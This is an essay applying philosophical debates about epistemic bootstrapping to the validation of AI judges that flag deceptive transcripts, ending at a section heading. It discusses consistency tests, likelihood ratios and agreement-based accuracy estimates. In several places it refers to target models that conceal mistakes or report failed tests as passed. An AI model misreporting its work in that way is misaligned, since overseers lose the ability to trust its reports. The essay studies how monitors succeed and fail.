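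I think Cohen is right about this, and the evaluator's column shows why. Her mistake comes before she computes J's agreement, when she calls the entries in her column facts without a good reason. Her arithmetic is fine, and so is inferring that a judge is accurate from 500 matches with the facts.

### Trusting perception before testing it

Cohen once traced the problem to theories that let people trust a source without prior justification. In his 2010 paper, he argues that people already have this justification, at least for perception, and that they get it by reasoning alone.

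Cohen's method is to reason from a supposition. If you see a pit bull running towards you and don't know whether pit bulls are usually dangerous, you can suppose that most of them are and infer that this one is. You then drop the supposition but keep the conditional belief that if most pit bulls are dangerous, this dog is. Cohen thinks the same can be done with colours. Before looking at a card, he supposes that it looks red and applies the rule that lets him infer from a thing's looking red that it is red. He then drops the supposition and keeps the belief that if the card looks red, it is red.

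He can do this for every colour with his eyes shut, so he is justified in thinking his colour vision reliable before anyone holds up a card. Cohen therefore concludes, unusually, that no step in the card test is a mistake, but that the test can't add to the justification available before it began. This means that pure reasoning can justify belief in something that might have been false. Cohen accepts this surprising result, and says that any theory with rules of inference that can go wrong will share it.

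Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, objects that experiences justify beliefs only when somebody actually has them. If something looks red to me, that experience justifies me in believing that it is red. Merely supposing that it looks red doesn't give me the experience, so I can't infer from the supposition that it is red. In an ordinary proof, I can reason from a supposition because I know what follows from it. Here I would have to know already that things that look red are usually red, which is what the reasoning was supposed to establish.

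Van Cleve illustrates this with Descartes, who held that whatever a person clearly and distinctly perceives is certain. Descartes thought an atheist could be certain of a theorem while clearly perceiving it. But once he and the atheist merely remembered perceiving it, only Descartes would still know the theorem, because he had proved that such perceptions are true. Cohen's method would let the atheist reach the same principle at once by supposing that he clearly perceives something, inferring that it is true, and generalising. Van Cleve thinks Descartes would be right to object.

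However the dispute about perception is resolved, the method can't validate J. The evaluator could suppose that J flags transcript 8, infer that the transcript is deceptive, and conclude without running J that if J flags transcript 8, the transcript is deceptive. But this reasoning uses the rule "if J flags a transcript, infer that it is deceptive", and Cohen holds that correct rules of inference are necessary truths about rationality. It can't be a necessary truth about rationality that a particular model with a particular prompt is good at spotting deception, because a laboratory could then validate J before training it.

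### Calling the whole process unreliable

Briesen recommends that reliabilists agree that Roxanne isn't justified but deny that their theory implies she is. Much like Bondy, he argues that bootstrapping is itself an unreliable process because it leads to the conclusion that a gauge is reliable whether or not it is.

Vogel had considered this reply and given three reasons against it. The first is that Roxanne's reasoning belongs to many types of process, some of them reliable. A reliabilist needs a reason to judge it as "bootstrapping" rather than as "deduction and induction from the readings of a good gauge". Briesen answers that reliabilists face this difficulty in every case. When Smith looks through her office window and recognises a maple tree, her process is reliable if we describe it as recognising a familiar tree in good light, and unreliable if we describe it as identifying trees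 behind solid obstructions. Reliabilists already need a way to choose the right description for Smith, and Briesen expects that a satisfactory method will also give the right answer about Roxanne.

This is a fair reply to Vogel, but it leaves the reliabilist with little explanation. Briesen requires the descriptions to fit our judgments about who is justified, including the judgment that Roxanne isn't. So we partly rely on her case to decide what the theory should be, and we can't then use the theory to explain independently why she is wrong.

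Vogel also objected that reliabilists need circular reasoning to answer the sceptic. Briesen separates two kinds of scepticism. The first is the view that our beliefs about the world aren't justified. Reliabilists can resist it without a circular argument, because they deny that a belief needs evidence to be justified. The second is the view that we aren't justified in believing that our beliefs are justified, and Briesen concedes that reliabilists may have no answer to it if they condemn bootstrapping. He thinks answering the first kind is enough, but it isn't enough for the evaluator, whose job is to find out whether she should trust J's verdicts. She needs to know that they are well founded, and the reply to the first kind shows only that they may be well founded without her knowing it.

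The remaining objection is that it is unclear how a process can be unreliable when every step in it is reliable. Briesen relies here on Jonathan Weisberg's proposed limit on inductive reasoning, which Igor Douven and Christoph Kelp have questioned. Barnett's point about step 4 also remains. If the reliabilist lets Roxanne keep all ten beliefs about the readings, Roxanne must still refuse to draw the obvious conclusion from what she takes to be a perfect record.

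### Scepticism or easy knowledge

The replies leave a dilemma. If we accept Cohen's principle for every source, Roxanne can check her gauge with a dipstick only if she already knows that her eyesight is reliable. To know that, she would need another source that she already knows is reliable, and so on, either without end or back to a source she has already used. This is the problem of the criterion again, and it would keep her from knowing anything through her sources. If we drop the principle, she can gain knowledge easily, but then nothing seems to stop her from concluding that the gauge is reliable just by reading it.

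Altschul finds both results hard to accept, and says he can't see why scepticism is any less tolerable than approving of bootstrapping. Barnett suggests a middle position, in which the principle applies to external sources, such as gauges and other people, but not to a person's own perception, memory and reasoning. Roxanne may then trust her eyes without first checking them, and she can use them to check the gauge. Barnett accepts that, on this view, using one's own faculties to verify those same faculties may be legitimate.

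Barnett argues in other work for treating our own faculties, such as eyesight and memory, differently from external sources, whereas Thomas Reid thought the two were on a par. The AI judge J is plainly an external source. If the distinction holds, the evaluator needs some reason to think J reliable before she believes its verdicts. If it fails, there is a serious problem about eyesight and memory, but that gives her no special reason to relax the requirement for J.

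A smaller version of the regress does reappear if the evaluator checks J only with other AI judges. To learn from a second judge, K, she needs a reason to think K is reliable, and if that reason comes from a third judge, she needs a reason to trust the third. But she can end the chain at any point by comparing a verdict with something other than a judge's opinion.

### The evaluator's dipstick

Roxanne's procedure looks so bad partly because she could have checked the tank with a dipstick. An evaluator may be able to make a similar check by reading the log of what the target model did, or by rerunning the tests that the model reported passing. Checking 50 transcripts this way takes more work than copying 500 verdicts into a column, but the result could justify some trust in J.

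McBride explains why having a dipstick makes a difference, using Martin Davies's distinction between deciding what to believe and settling a question. When I am deciding what to believe, I can start from what I already believe and see what follows. To settle a question, I have to treat it as open, and I can't use evidence that would lose its force if the answer were no. For example, the fact that a table looks red can't settle whether it is a white table under red lights, but looking for the lights might.

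Validation is meant to settle whether J is reliable. An evaluator who treats that question as open can't use J's verdicts as facts, because they stop being evidence once she supposes that J may be unreliable. The log is still evidence under that supposition. This also explains why her reasoning can feel acceptable to her. Someone who already trusts J and wants to know what else to believe may reasonably conclude that J has been right so far, but that person isn't testing J.

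McBride also argues that easy reasoning seems less bad when no better evidence is available. He suggests that if someone has no way of getting evidence about red lights, we may allow that they know from the look of the table that there are none, because otherwise we would have to accept scepticism. An evaluator with very long transcripts and no logs might hope that this exception applies to them.

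She shouldn't, for two reasons. First, the pressure to make an exception comes from the threat of scepticism, but not knowing how accurate J is on these transcripts is an ordinary gap in a laboratory's knowledge and poses no such threat. Second, evidence that happens to be missing is different from evidence that nobody could have. A laboratory that kept no logs of the last 500 sessions can log the next 500, just as Roxanne could buy a dipstick.

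Bootstrapping can also recur after a proper check. Suppose the evaluator has compared J with the logs of 1,000 sessions and knows that it is right 91.5% of the time. She then runs J on 10,000 new transcripts, believes each verdict, and adds 10,000 successes to J's record. Weisberg raised a similar case against Cohen. In it, a woman who already knows that a newspaper is reliable becomes slightly more confident in its next sentence each time she reads one. Cohen replies that the woman could have named the first sentence "Bill" before opening the paper and been just as confident that Bill was true. By reading the paper, she learns the content of Bill but gains no new reason to think that the paper is reliable.

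In the same way, the evaluator could have been 91.5% confident in J's next verdict before J produced it. She may learn something about the transcript from the verdict, but the verdict doesn't make J more accurate than it was in the logs. Yet J's accuracy in her enlarged record would be 99.2%, and if J performs as it did before, about 850 of the new verdicts recorded as successes are mistakes.

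## Whether the test could have counted against the judge

The evaluator who fills in her "what happened" column from J's verdicts knows before she starts that J will score 100%. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, argues that bootstrapping is flawed partly because it permits this kind of no-lose investigation, which may support a claim but which the investigator knows can't count against it. He connects this objection to Karl Popper's view that people can test a theory only if some observation could falsify it, and traces the idea back to Francis Bacon.

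### The king and the jester

Titelbaum's definition concerns a claim p, a time t₁ before the investigation and a particular later time t₂. Write Just₁(p) for "the investigator is justified in believing p at t₁", and Know₁[…] for what she knows at t₁. The investigation is no-lose if three things hold:

1. She is not yet justified in believing p: ¬Just₁(p).
2. She knows that she won't end up justified in believing that p is false: Know₁[¬Just₂(¬p)].
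3. She knows that if p is true, she will end up justified in believing it: Know₁[p → Just₂(p)].

Suppose that reliabilism is true and the evaluator knows it. She starts with no opinion about whether J is reliable. She knows that copying J's verdicts will never reveal a mistake. She also knows that if J is reliable, the entries in her column will be justified, and so will her conclusion that J is reliable. Titelbaum holds that, apart from a few special cases, any theory of justification that permits this is false.

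His own example is about Giacomo, a jester who arrives from Italy at the court of the King of England. The King has heard from an unreliable source that Giacomo is a ladies' man. To settle the matter, he orders Giacomo to tell the court about his conquests. Giacomo must tell true stories if the rumour is true and invent convincing ones if it is false. The penalty for disobedience is death, so the King knows that he will hear nothing that suggests the rumour is false. Giacomo talks all evening, and his stories happen to be true.

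Titelbaum thinks it absurd that the King could become justified in believing the rumour this way. In another version, the King leaves the room and later asks an earl whether Giacomo told plenty of stories, knowing what the earl will answer. If the answer could justify his belief, the King would have a reason to seek out a conversation he could have written down beforehand. The evaluator could likewise type "100%" into her report before running the comparison.

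Vogel had already considered this complaint about Roxanne and doubted it, because people know that they are conscious even though the process by which they know it could never give a different answer. Titelbaum replies that this is not a no-lose investigation, because anyone who knows anything at t₁ is already justified in believing that she is conscious and so has nothing to gain. The evaluator starts without any justified opinion about J, so she does have something to gain.

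Some one-sided inquiries are also harmless. Titelbaum imagines someone checking the positive integers in order for one with a certain property. The search might find one, but it could never show that none exists. His definition excludes this case because the searcher doesn't know of any particular date by which she would have succeeded. The same is true of a tester who tries prompt after prompt, looking for one that makes J pass a deceptive transcript.

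### Which theories rule out no-lose investigations

If nobody is ever justified in believing anything, they are trivially ruled out. Theories that reject closure can also rule them out, by blocking Roxanne's inference from claims about the tank to a claim about the gauge. On Wright's theory, people are entitled to trust perception before they investigate it, so the first condition fails. On the same theory, Roxanne's gauge can't support anything until she has evidence that it works.

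The remaining escape relies on a principle that Titelbaum calls Negative Self-Intimation: if someone isn't justified in believing a claim, she is justified in believing that she isn't. He combines it with closure and with Epistemic Reflection, the principle that if someone is justified now in believing that she will later be justified in believing p, she is justified in believing p now. The proof supposes that a no-lose investigation is possible and derives a contradiction:

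1. Suppose that at t₂ the investigator isn't justified in believing p.
2. By Negative Self-Intimation, she is justified in believing that she isn't.
3. She also knows that she would be justified in believing p if p were true. By closure, she is therefore justified in believing that p is false.
4. But she can't end a no-lose investigation justified in believing that. So at t₂ she must be justified in believing p.
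5. She can work this out at t₁, so at t₁ she is justified in believing that she will be justified in believing p.
6. By Epistemic Reflection, she is justified in believing p at t₁. But in a no-lose investigation, she isn't.

Epistemic Reflection has exceptions, such as when someone expects to remember the evidence for a claim but forget the reason for distrusting it. Titelbaum sets these cases aside, but a laboratory can lose information in much the same way if it keeps a table of labels but not the record that J produced them.

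Reliabilists who accept closure can't use this proof, because Roxanne may be unable to tell whether her gauge is reliable, and so whether her beliefs are justified. Titelbaum suggests, without proving it, that people who want to avoid both scepticism and no-lose investigations must give up either closure or externalism.

He also suggests that Negative Self-Intimation may capture part of what makes a check independent, because an independent check lets the investigator notice bad news. This fits J well, since a wrong verdict produces a visible mismatch if the evaluator compares J with the logs, but another match if she compares J with itself.

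### What the evaluator would have believed if J were unreliable

Under Titelbaum's definition, whether an investigation is no-lose depends on what the investigator knows in advance. Suppose a colleague gives the evaluator the completed column without telling her that J filled it in. She doesn't know that J is bound to score 100%, so her investigation isn't no-lose, but its result is just as worthless.

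Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick proposed versions of the sensitivity condition on knowledge, which says that a person knows p only if she would not believe p if p were false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a guru who would call himself reliable even if he weren't. The evaluator's belief that J is reliable also fails the condition. If J were unreliable, its verdicts would still match the column and she would still believe it was reliable, whether or not she knew where the column came from.

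Sensitivity is probably too strong to require of all knowledge because, as Vogel has pointed out, some knowledge gained by induction lacks it. Suppose the evaluator has compared J with the logs of 1,000 sessions and expects it to do about as well tomorrow. If somebody secretly replaced the model overnight, she would still expect this. Her expectation still seems well founded, and if nobody touches the model, she may well know that it is true. Melchior argues that sensitivity is necessary for checking something but not for knowing it. This seems right, because someone who checks whether J is reliable needs a procedure that would have given a different result if J were unreliable.

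Whether a self-check would expose an unreliable source depends on how the source goes wrong. Goldman points out that if eyesight were randomly unreliable, people would form a great many inconsistent beliefs and wouldn't think their eyesight reliable. So perhaps they can know that it is reliable after all. The encyclopedia answers that eyesight might instead be systematically wrong, and people would then go on trusting it. Cohen similarly observes that, in his test with coloured cards, systematically wrong colour vision would give him no reason for doubt while he was using it to test itself.

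### Bootstrapping when the data could have gone the other way

In 2010 Jonathan Weisberg proposed No Feedback, a principle against bootstrapping. It applies when someone infers intermediate conclusions from her original evidence and then uses them to support a final conclusion. Under this principle, the intermediate conclusions can't make the final conclusion probable enough if the original evidence doesn't do so without them.

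The evaluator's original evidence is a list of 500 flags and passes, which an unreliable judge could also have produced. She derived everything in her column from that list, so under No Feedback she can't infer from the column that J is reliable.

Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think Weisberg rejects too much and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block Roxanne's reasoning. They draw on an older debate about Clark Glymour's theory of scientific testing, also called bootstrapping. Scientists often rely on one part of a theory to interpret the measurements they use to test another part, and banning this would make much of science impossible.

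Douven and Meijs (2006), in *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative*, reconstruct Glymour's conditions. Evidence confirms a theory made up of several hypotheses if it is consistent with the theory and the following holds for each hypothesis H:

- If we take some of the other hypotheses for granted, the evidence supports H.
- If we take those same hypotheses for granted, some other possible evidence would have counted against H.
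- There is no set of hypotheses in the theory relative to which the actual evidence counts against H.

Glymour at first allowed a hypothesis to be used to confirm itself, which came to be called "macho-bootstrapping". He stopped allowing this after other philosophers criticised it.

Suppose the evaluator has J's verdicts and a program that searches the logs for failed tests the target model reported as passed, and she has checked neither. She can test J by assuming the program is accurate, or test the program by assuming J is. Frequent disagreement would count against both, so agreement can support both. Her original column doesn't provide this kind of test, because she assumed J was accurate when interpreting the evidence for its accuracy, and no verdict could have counted against J.

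Douven and Meijs answer the charge of circularity by asking how a theory could fail such a test if the test were circular. Their answer is good but incomplete, because they also warn that an error in one hypothesis may compensate for an error in another. If J and the program both miss failures in a log that breaks off early, they will agree and both be wrong. Testing each hypothesis in several different ways reduces this risk.

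There is also a probabilistic reason why a result that was bound to occur gives no support. Let H be the hypothesis, A the assumptions taken for granted and E the evidence. Then:

p(H | A) = p(H | A and E) × p(E | A) + p(H | A and not E) × p(not E | A)

The probability of H before the test is the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if observing E would raise the probability of H, not observing E must lower it. If E is certain, it carries all the weight in that average, so observing it doesn't change the probability of H. If the evaluator thought J was 50% likely to be reliable before she scored it against itself, she should still think so afterwards.

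### Steup's three kinds of bootstrapping

In *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, Matthias Steup also thinks some bootstrapping is acceptable. He distinguishes three kinds. Using a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability is foolish, because the ball is plainly unreliable. Believing a witness is reliable only because he says so is dogmatic. But when a witness gives a rich body of testimony, people can use it critically to judge how reliable he is.

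Courtrooms offer a familiar example of the critical kind. A witness who describes a whole evening gives the jury many chances to find a conflict, either within his story or between it and something they already know. If they find none, they have some reason to trust him that they wouldn't have if he had only said "I'm reliable".

A laboratory would be foolish to ask J whether to trust J's rubric when it already knows that the rubric rewards concealed mistakes. It would be dogmatic if it relied on J's own assessment that its verdicts are accurate. A more critical evaluator would read J's explanations for several hundred verdicts and look for places where J treats similar transcripts differently or cites a step that the transcript doesn't contain.

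A witness who has carefully prepared a false story can still fool Steup's critical juror. Goldman's distinction explains why. Careless errors tend to produce contradictions, but an error that runs consistently through the whole story need not.

### Testing judges for consistency

Researchers can use the same idea to test AI judges without human labels. Scoring J against a second run of J can fail, unlike scoring it against the same run. Suppose another judge, R, has the same accuracy as J, 91.5%, but makes its errors at random, independently on each run. Two runs of R will disagree on about 156 of 1,000 transcripts (2 × 0.085 × 0.915 = 15.6%). If J makes the same 85 errors every time, two runs of J will never disagree. J would do better on this test even though the two judges are equally accurate.

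*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025) develops consistency testing into a suite called SAGE. It has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, a judge compares all 15 pairs of answers twice, once in each order, and either picks the better answer or declares a tie. A full run takes 19,500 verdicts and costs less than $7. By the paper's estimate, people would need 100 days and about $82,000 to do the same work on the harder answers.

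SAGE uses two measures. Instability is the share of pairs for which swapping the order of the two answers changes the result. The other measure is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts on a question that would have to change for them all to fit some ranking of the six answers, with ties allowed. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A whichever answer comes first, at least two verdicts must change before any ranking fits. If the answers have a true order of quality, correct verdicts would fit it, so the judge must have made at least that many errors.

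The suite has an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, with six answers from one model. Of thirteen models available in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent, with an instability of 7.2% on the easy set and 25.0% on the hard set. The least consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 57.3% on the hard set. Making Gemini's verdicts on the hard set consistent would have required changing an average of 4.08 of the 30 per question, so at least about 14% of them were wrong.

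Nearly all of these violations came from swapping the order. An instability of 25% means 3.75 unstable pairs per question, and each needs at least one change before any ranking can fit. That leaves only about 0.3 changes per question for circular preferences.

The paper argues that consistency can stand in for accuracy. Among the thirteen models, the more consistent judges tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between instability and error rate on labelled questions was 0.89 for questions from RewardBench 2, a test of judges, and 0.80 for a part of another test, LLMBar, in which the wrong answer is written to look attractive. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both measures.)

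But this doesn't rule out a judge that is consistent and wrong. More capable models may be both more consistent and more accurate, but a developer can improve consistency alone. In one experiment, the judges wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair of answers, which reduced instability by 16.1%. Even a bad rubric can have this effect if it is fixed, so J would very consistently apply the rubric that rewards concealed mistakes.

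The table shows how some very bad judges would do on these tests and on a third, in which the two answers are identical and the right verdict is a tie.

| Judge's policy | Swapped order | Consistent ranking | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks an answer at random | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Always picks the first answer | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Picks the first answer unless the two are identical | Fails | Fails | Passes |
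| Always declares a tie | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Picks the longer answer, or ties if the lengths are equal | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Picks the worse answer, or ties if they are equally good | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The tests can catch a systematic error if it depends on something they vary. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer contradicts itself when the two answers are swapped. But swapping the answers doesn't change their lengths, so it can't reveal a preference for length. Passing these tests rules out judges that are erratic or swayed by position, but not judges that consistently give the same wrong verdict.

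SAGE concludes that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard, but it measured people differently from AI judges. Twenty graduate students judged a sample of 50 questions, and their instability was 14.5% on the easy set and 33.2% on the hard set. Different people judged the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people, whereas the test compared each AI judge with itself. Combining several people's labels also partly cancels errors that differ from person to person, but rerunning an AI judge doesn't cancel its steady errors.

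### Testing judges on identical answers

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that pass the identical-answers test can also pick the better of two different answers. They call a preference between identical answers "dark current", after the current a light sensor produces in darkness.

The test used 102 questions from RewardBench 2. For each question, the judge compared the benchmark's preferred answer with an exact copy and, separately, with a rejected answer of similar length. Two models served as judges, each under a neutral prompt to pick the better answer and a strict prompt to pick one only if it had a material advantage. To pass on the pairs with a rejected answer, a judge needed a success rate whose lower 95% confidence bound was at least 75%, with ties counted as failures.

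| Judge | Preferences between identical answers | Preferred answer chosen on real pairs | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% |

All four judges scored perfectly on identical answers, but the two given the strict prompt missed the threshold on real pairs. Under the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B declared a tie in 67 of 204 real comparisons and picked the wrong answer in 16. Under the neutral prompt, it declared one tie and picked the wrong answer in 35. The strict prompt might suit a laboratory for which a wrong choice is much worse than a tie. However, a perfect score on identical answers doesn't show whether a judge can tell good answers from bad.

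On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b with the neutral prompt had the opposite result. It passed the test on real pairs but failed the one on identical answers, where it preferred one of the two in 2 of 102 cases. That was too many to show, at the chosen confidence level, that its true rate of such preferences was below 5%.

The identical-answers test also does not rule out a preference for position. In a smaller experiment, Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 comparisons of identical, non-blank texts. But when Usami and colleagues gave it 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, it chose the same position in both orders for 58 of them. Llama resembles the judge in the third row of the earlier table.

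A judge can also do well on average but poorly in one area. On another 485 questions, a Qwen3.5 model showed no preference between identical answers, and under the strict prompt it agreed with the benchmark in about 80% of real comparisons. But it agreed in only 37.7% of comparisons on questions about following precise instructions.

Usami and colleagues fixed the questions and thresholds for the 102-question study before they ran the judges. When Qwen3.6-35B's lower bound fell half a percentage point below the threshold, they reported a miss. A developer who hadn't fixed these in advance could reword J's prompt after every failure and publish only the eventual pass. Each run could fail, but the developer would know beforehand that the published result would be favourable.

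The failure that a test could reveal also has to be relevant to the judge's accuracy. In one audit, the model Devstral Small 2 broke the required output format in 211 of 612 responses, so it received no score. If the judge J passed this check, the evaluator would learn that J can follow a formatting instruction, which an inaccurate judge can do too.

A test without human labels can still detect consistent errors if something other than a judge determines the right answers. For another experiment, Usami and colleagues wrote 96 sets of small programs, each with two correct versions and a faulty one. They ran the programs on every permitted input, 51,960 in all, to confirm which were correct. All three judges declared ties between the correct versions. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b preferred the correct program to the faulty one every time, and a Qwen3.8 model did so in 96% of comparisons.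 A judge that consistently preferred faulty programs would have failed this test, even though it would have passed every consistency test.

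## How much support circular evidence gives

Many validations give more support than a perfect score that Judge J was bound to get, but less than a good score against confirmed answers. One example is a validation that uses labels from a related model. Probabilities can show how much support each validation gives. In this section, Pr(X) is the probability of X given the evaluator's present evidence, and Pr(X | Y) is the probability of X if she also learned Y.

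### How far to trust an untested source

Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions and is equally likely to be right every time or to be guessing, which would make it right half the time. Barnett works out how confident a person should be in its next answer by weighting each possible accuracy by its probability:

½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%

This is the source's expected reliability, ER. The general formula is:

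ER = Σ Pr(Rel = n%) × n%

Rel is the source's actual accuracy, n% is one of its possible values, and Σ means adding up the terms for all those values.

Barnett argues that a person's confidence in a report should equal the source's expected reliability, provided the report is neutral. If S(p) means that the source reports p, a report is neutral when:

Pr(p | S(p)) = Pr(not-p | S(not-p))

The condition is that a report of p is as likely to be true as a report of not-p would have been. This can fail if p was more or less probable than not-p to begin with, or if the source makes more mistakes in one direction, like a medical test that gives many false alarms.

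J's verdicts are not neutral. J is right about 91.5% of the original 1,000 transcripts, but a flag from J deserves only 57% confidence and a pass deserves 95.5%. For a source that is equally accurate on both kinds of item, Barnett gives a formula that takes the starting probability into account:

Pr(p | S(p)) = ER × Pr(p) / [ER × Pr(p) + (1 − ER) × Pr(not-p)]

If one transcript in ten is deceptive and the source's expected reliability is 75%, a flag raises the probability of deception from 10% to 25%. An evaluator who gave every flag 75% confidence would be far too trusting. In the next few examples, half the items in each test set are deceptive and the judges are equally accurate on deceptive and honest items, so the simpler rule applies.

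### Alice and Charles

Under Cohen's principle, people need justification for thinking a source reliable before they believe it, so Roxanne, who lacks that justification, should not believe her fuel gauge. Barnett describes two people who obey this principle and still bootstrap.

Alice meets an islander who is equally likely to be a knight, who is always right, or a knave, who is always wrong, so his expected reliability is 50%. She thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and he tells her that it will rain. Suppose she becomes 60% confident of rain. He is right about the rain if and only if he is a knight, so she must now be 60% confident that he is a knight. She has become more confident in him just by hearing his forecast, even though she doesn't fully believe it. If she had stayed at 50% about the rain, she would have stayed at 50% about him too.

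Charles has a barometer that reads either "high" or "low". He knows that it is either 95% or 100% accurate, with equal probability. Its expected accuracy is therefore 97.5%, which gives him good reason to believe its readings, but he becomes certain of each one. After 100 days he is certain that it has been right 100 times in a row. A 95% accurate barometer would do this only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰), so he concludes that his is perfect. If he had been 97.5% confident in each reading, he would have expected about 97.5 of the 100 to be correct. He should have expected the same number before the first day, so he would have had no reason to change his mind about the barometer.

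The source that is either perfect or guessing shows why any excess trust has this effect. After a long series of questions, almost certainly either all its answers are right or about half are. Let q be a person's confidence that all of them are right. Unless she trusts some answers more than others, her confidence in each one should be:

q + (1 − q)/2

If she is 75% confident in each answer, q is 50%, as it was at the start. If she is 85% confident in each, q is 70%. She is 20 percentage points more confident that the source is perfect because she started out 10 points more confident in each answer, although she has learned nothing about the source.

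When the evaluator copied J's verdicts into her "what happened" column, she effectively treated each one as certain. Suppose she thinks J is equally likely to be 90% accurate or to be guessing, which gives it an expected accuracy of 70%. If she had written "70% likely" beside each verdict, the completed column would have implied that J is right about 70% of the time, which was her initial estimate. Bootstrapping with the right amount of trust does no harm, but it provides no new evidence about J's accuracy.

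### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence E supports a hypothesis H. It compares how probable E would be if H were true with how probable E would be if H were false:

likelihood ratio = Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | not-H)

It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of H are Pr(H) / Pr(not-H), so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 and a probability of 80% is odds of 4. To update on E, multiply:

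new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 supports H, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing.

Let H be the hypothesis that J is 90% accurate, and suppose the only alternative is that J is guessing. Before the test, the two are equally likely, so the odds are 1. When J's own verdicts serve as the labels, J is certain to get a perfect score under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/1 = 1, and the probability of H stays at 50% however many items the test has.

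Now suppose J judges ten items whose answers the evaluator knows independently of J, and gets nine right. The probability of exactly nine is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 38.7%, if J is 90% accurate, and 10 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 1%, if J is guessing. The result is about 40 times as likely if J is 90% accurate as if J is guessing, so the probability that J is 90% accurate rises from 50% to about 97.5%.

This test could also have produced evidence against J. Each correct verdict multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each mistake multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Eight correct verdicts would have raised the probability to about 82%, but seven would have lowered it to 33% and five to under 1%.

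When a source vouches for itself, the likelihood ratio is usually small. In Barnett's example, Carol knows that two islanders, A and B, are each equally likely to be a knight, who always tells the truth, or a fool, who answers at random. If A calls B a knight, she should be 75% confident that B is one. If A calls himself a knight, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, so she should be only 67% confident that he is one. A fool is as accurate about himself as about others, but he can wrongly call others either knights or fools, while the only mistake he can make about himself is to call himself a knight.

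The same applies if the evaluator asks J whether it is the 90% accurate kind of judge. If J answers this question as accurately as any other, a yes has a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and raises the probability to 64%. But a guessing judge may be much more likely to output yes to a question about its own quality than to flag an honest transcript. If it always outputs yes to that question, the ratio falls to 0.9, and a yes slightly lowers the probability that J is accurate.

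### Labels that partly copy the judge

Likelihood ratios also apply to the intermediate cases. Suppose a related model supplies the labels. For a share s of the items, its label matches J's verdict whether or not the verdict is right, and for the rest its label is correct. If J's accuracy is a, J matches the labels at a rate of:

s + (1 − s) × a

When s is 80%, a 90% accurate judge matches 98% of the labels and a guessing judge matches 90%. The table shows how much support a ten-item test would then give if we start from a 50% probability that J is 90% accurate.

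| Share of labels that copy J | Ratio for 10 matches | New probability | Ratio for 9 matches | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 357 | 99.7% | 40 | 97.5% |
| 50% | 10.6 | 91% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 80% | 2.3 | 70% | 0.43 | 30% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | cannot happen | – |

Partly circular labels can therefore give some support, but the same score can count for or against J depending on how many of the labels copy it. Nine matches out of ten are evidence that J is a good judge if the labels are independent. If 80% of the labels copy J, that score is evidence against it, because a good judge would then have been likely to match all ten.

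A larger test can make up for copying if the evaluator knows how much there is. With s at 80%, 98 matches out of 100 have a ratio of about 170, which is stronger evidence than nine matches out of ten on fully independent labels. But if s is really 96%, a guessing judge would also match 98% of the labels. Both cases produce the same score, so the evaluator needs other evidence of how often the labelling model repeats J's mistakes.

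### Working out accuracy from agreement alone

If the evidence is weaker because of copying, judges that make mistakes independently might be able to check one another. With three such judges, an evaluator can work out each one's accuracy without labels.

The method makes two assumptions. The first is that the judges' errors are independent: on deceptive items, one judge's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely, and the same holds on honest items. The second is that each judge is equally accurate on both classes. Let aᵢ be judge i's accuracy, and rescale it as:

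cᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1

A perfect judge has c = 1, a guessing judge has c = 0, and a judge that is always wrong has c = −1. Since there are only two possible verdicts, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. The rate at which judges i and j agree is therefore:

aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) = (1 + cᵢcⱼ)/2

The evaluator can count agreements without knowing any of the correct answers. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives cᵢcⱼ, which we can call mᵢⱼ.

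Two judges aren't enough. If they agree 68% of the time, both may be 80% accurate, or one may be perfect and the other 68% accurate. A third judge gives her three equations for three unknowns, and she can solve them for the first judge:

c₁² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃

For example, suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then m₁₂ = 0.48, m₁₃ = 0.32 and m₂₃ = 0.24, so c₁² is 0.64. If c₁ is positive, it is 0.8, so judge 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

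Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) use this method in *Fast and Three-rious* to produce training labels from rough sources such as keyword searches. They code each verdict and each true label as +1 or −1. When they multiply each of two judges' verdicts by the true label, then multiply the two products together, the true label cancels because its square is always 1.

The evaluator never treats a verdict as true, and judges that were guessing would have agreed only about half the time, so this is not bootstrapping. But what she can conclude depends on the two assumptions and on the sign of c.

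### How shared errors and reversed judges defeat the method

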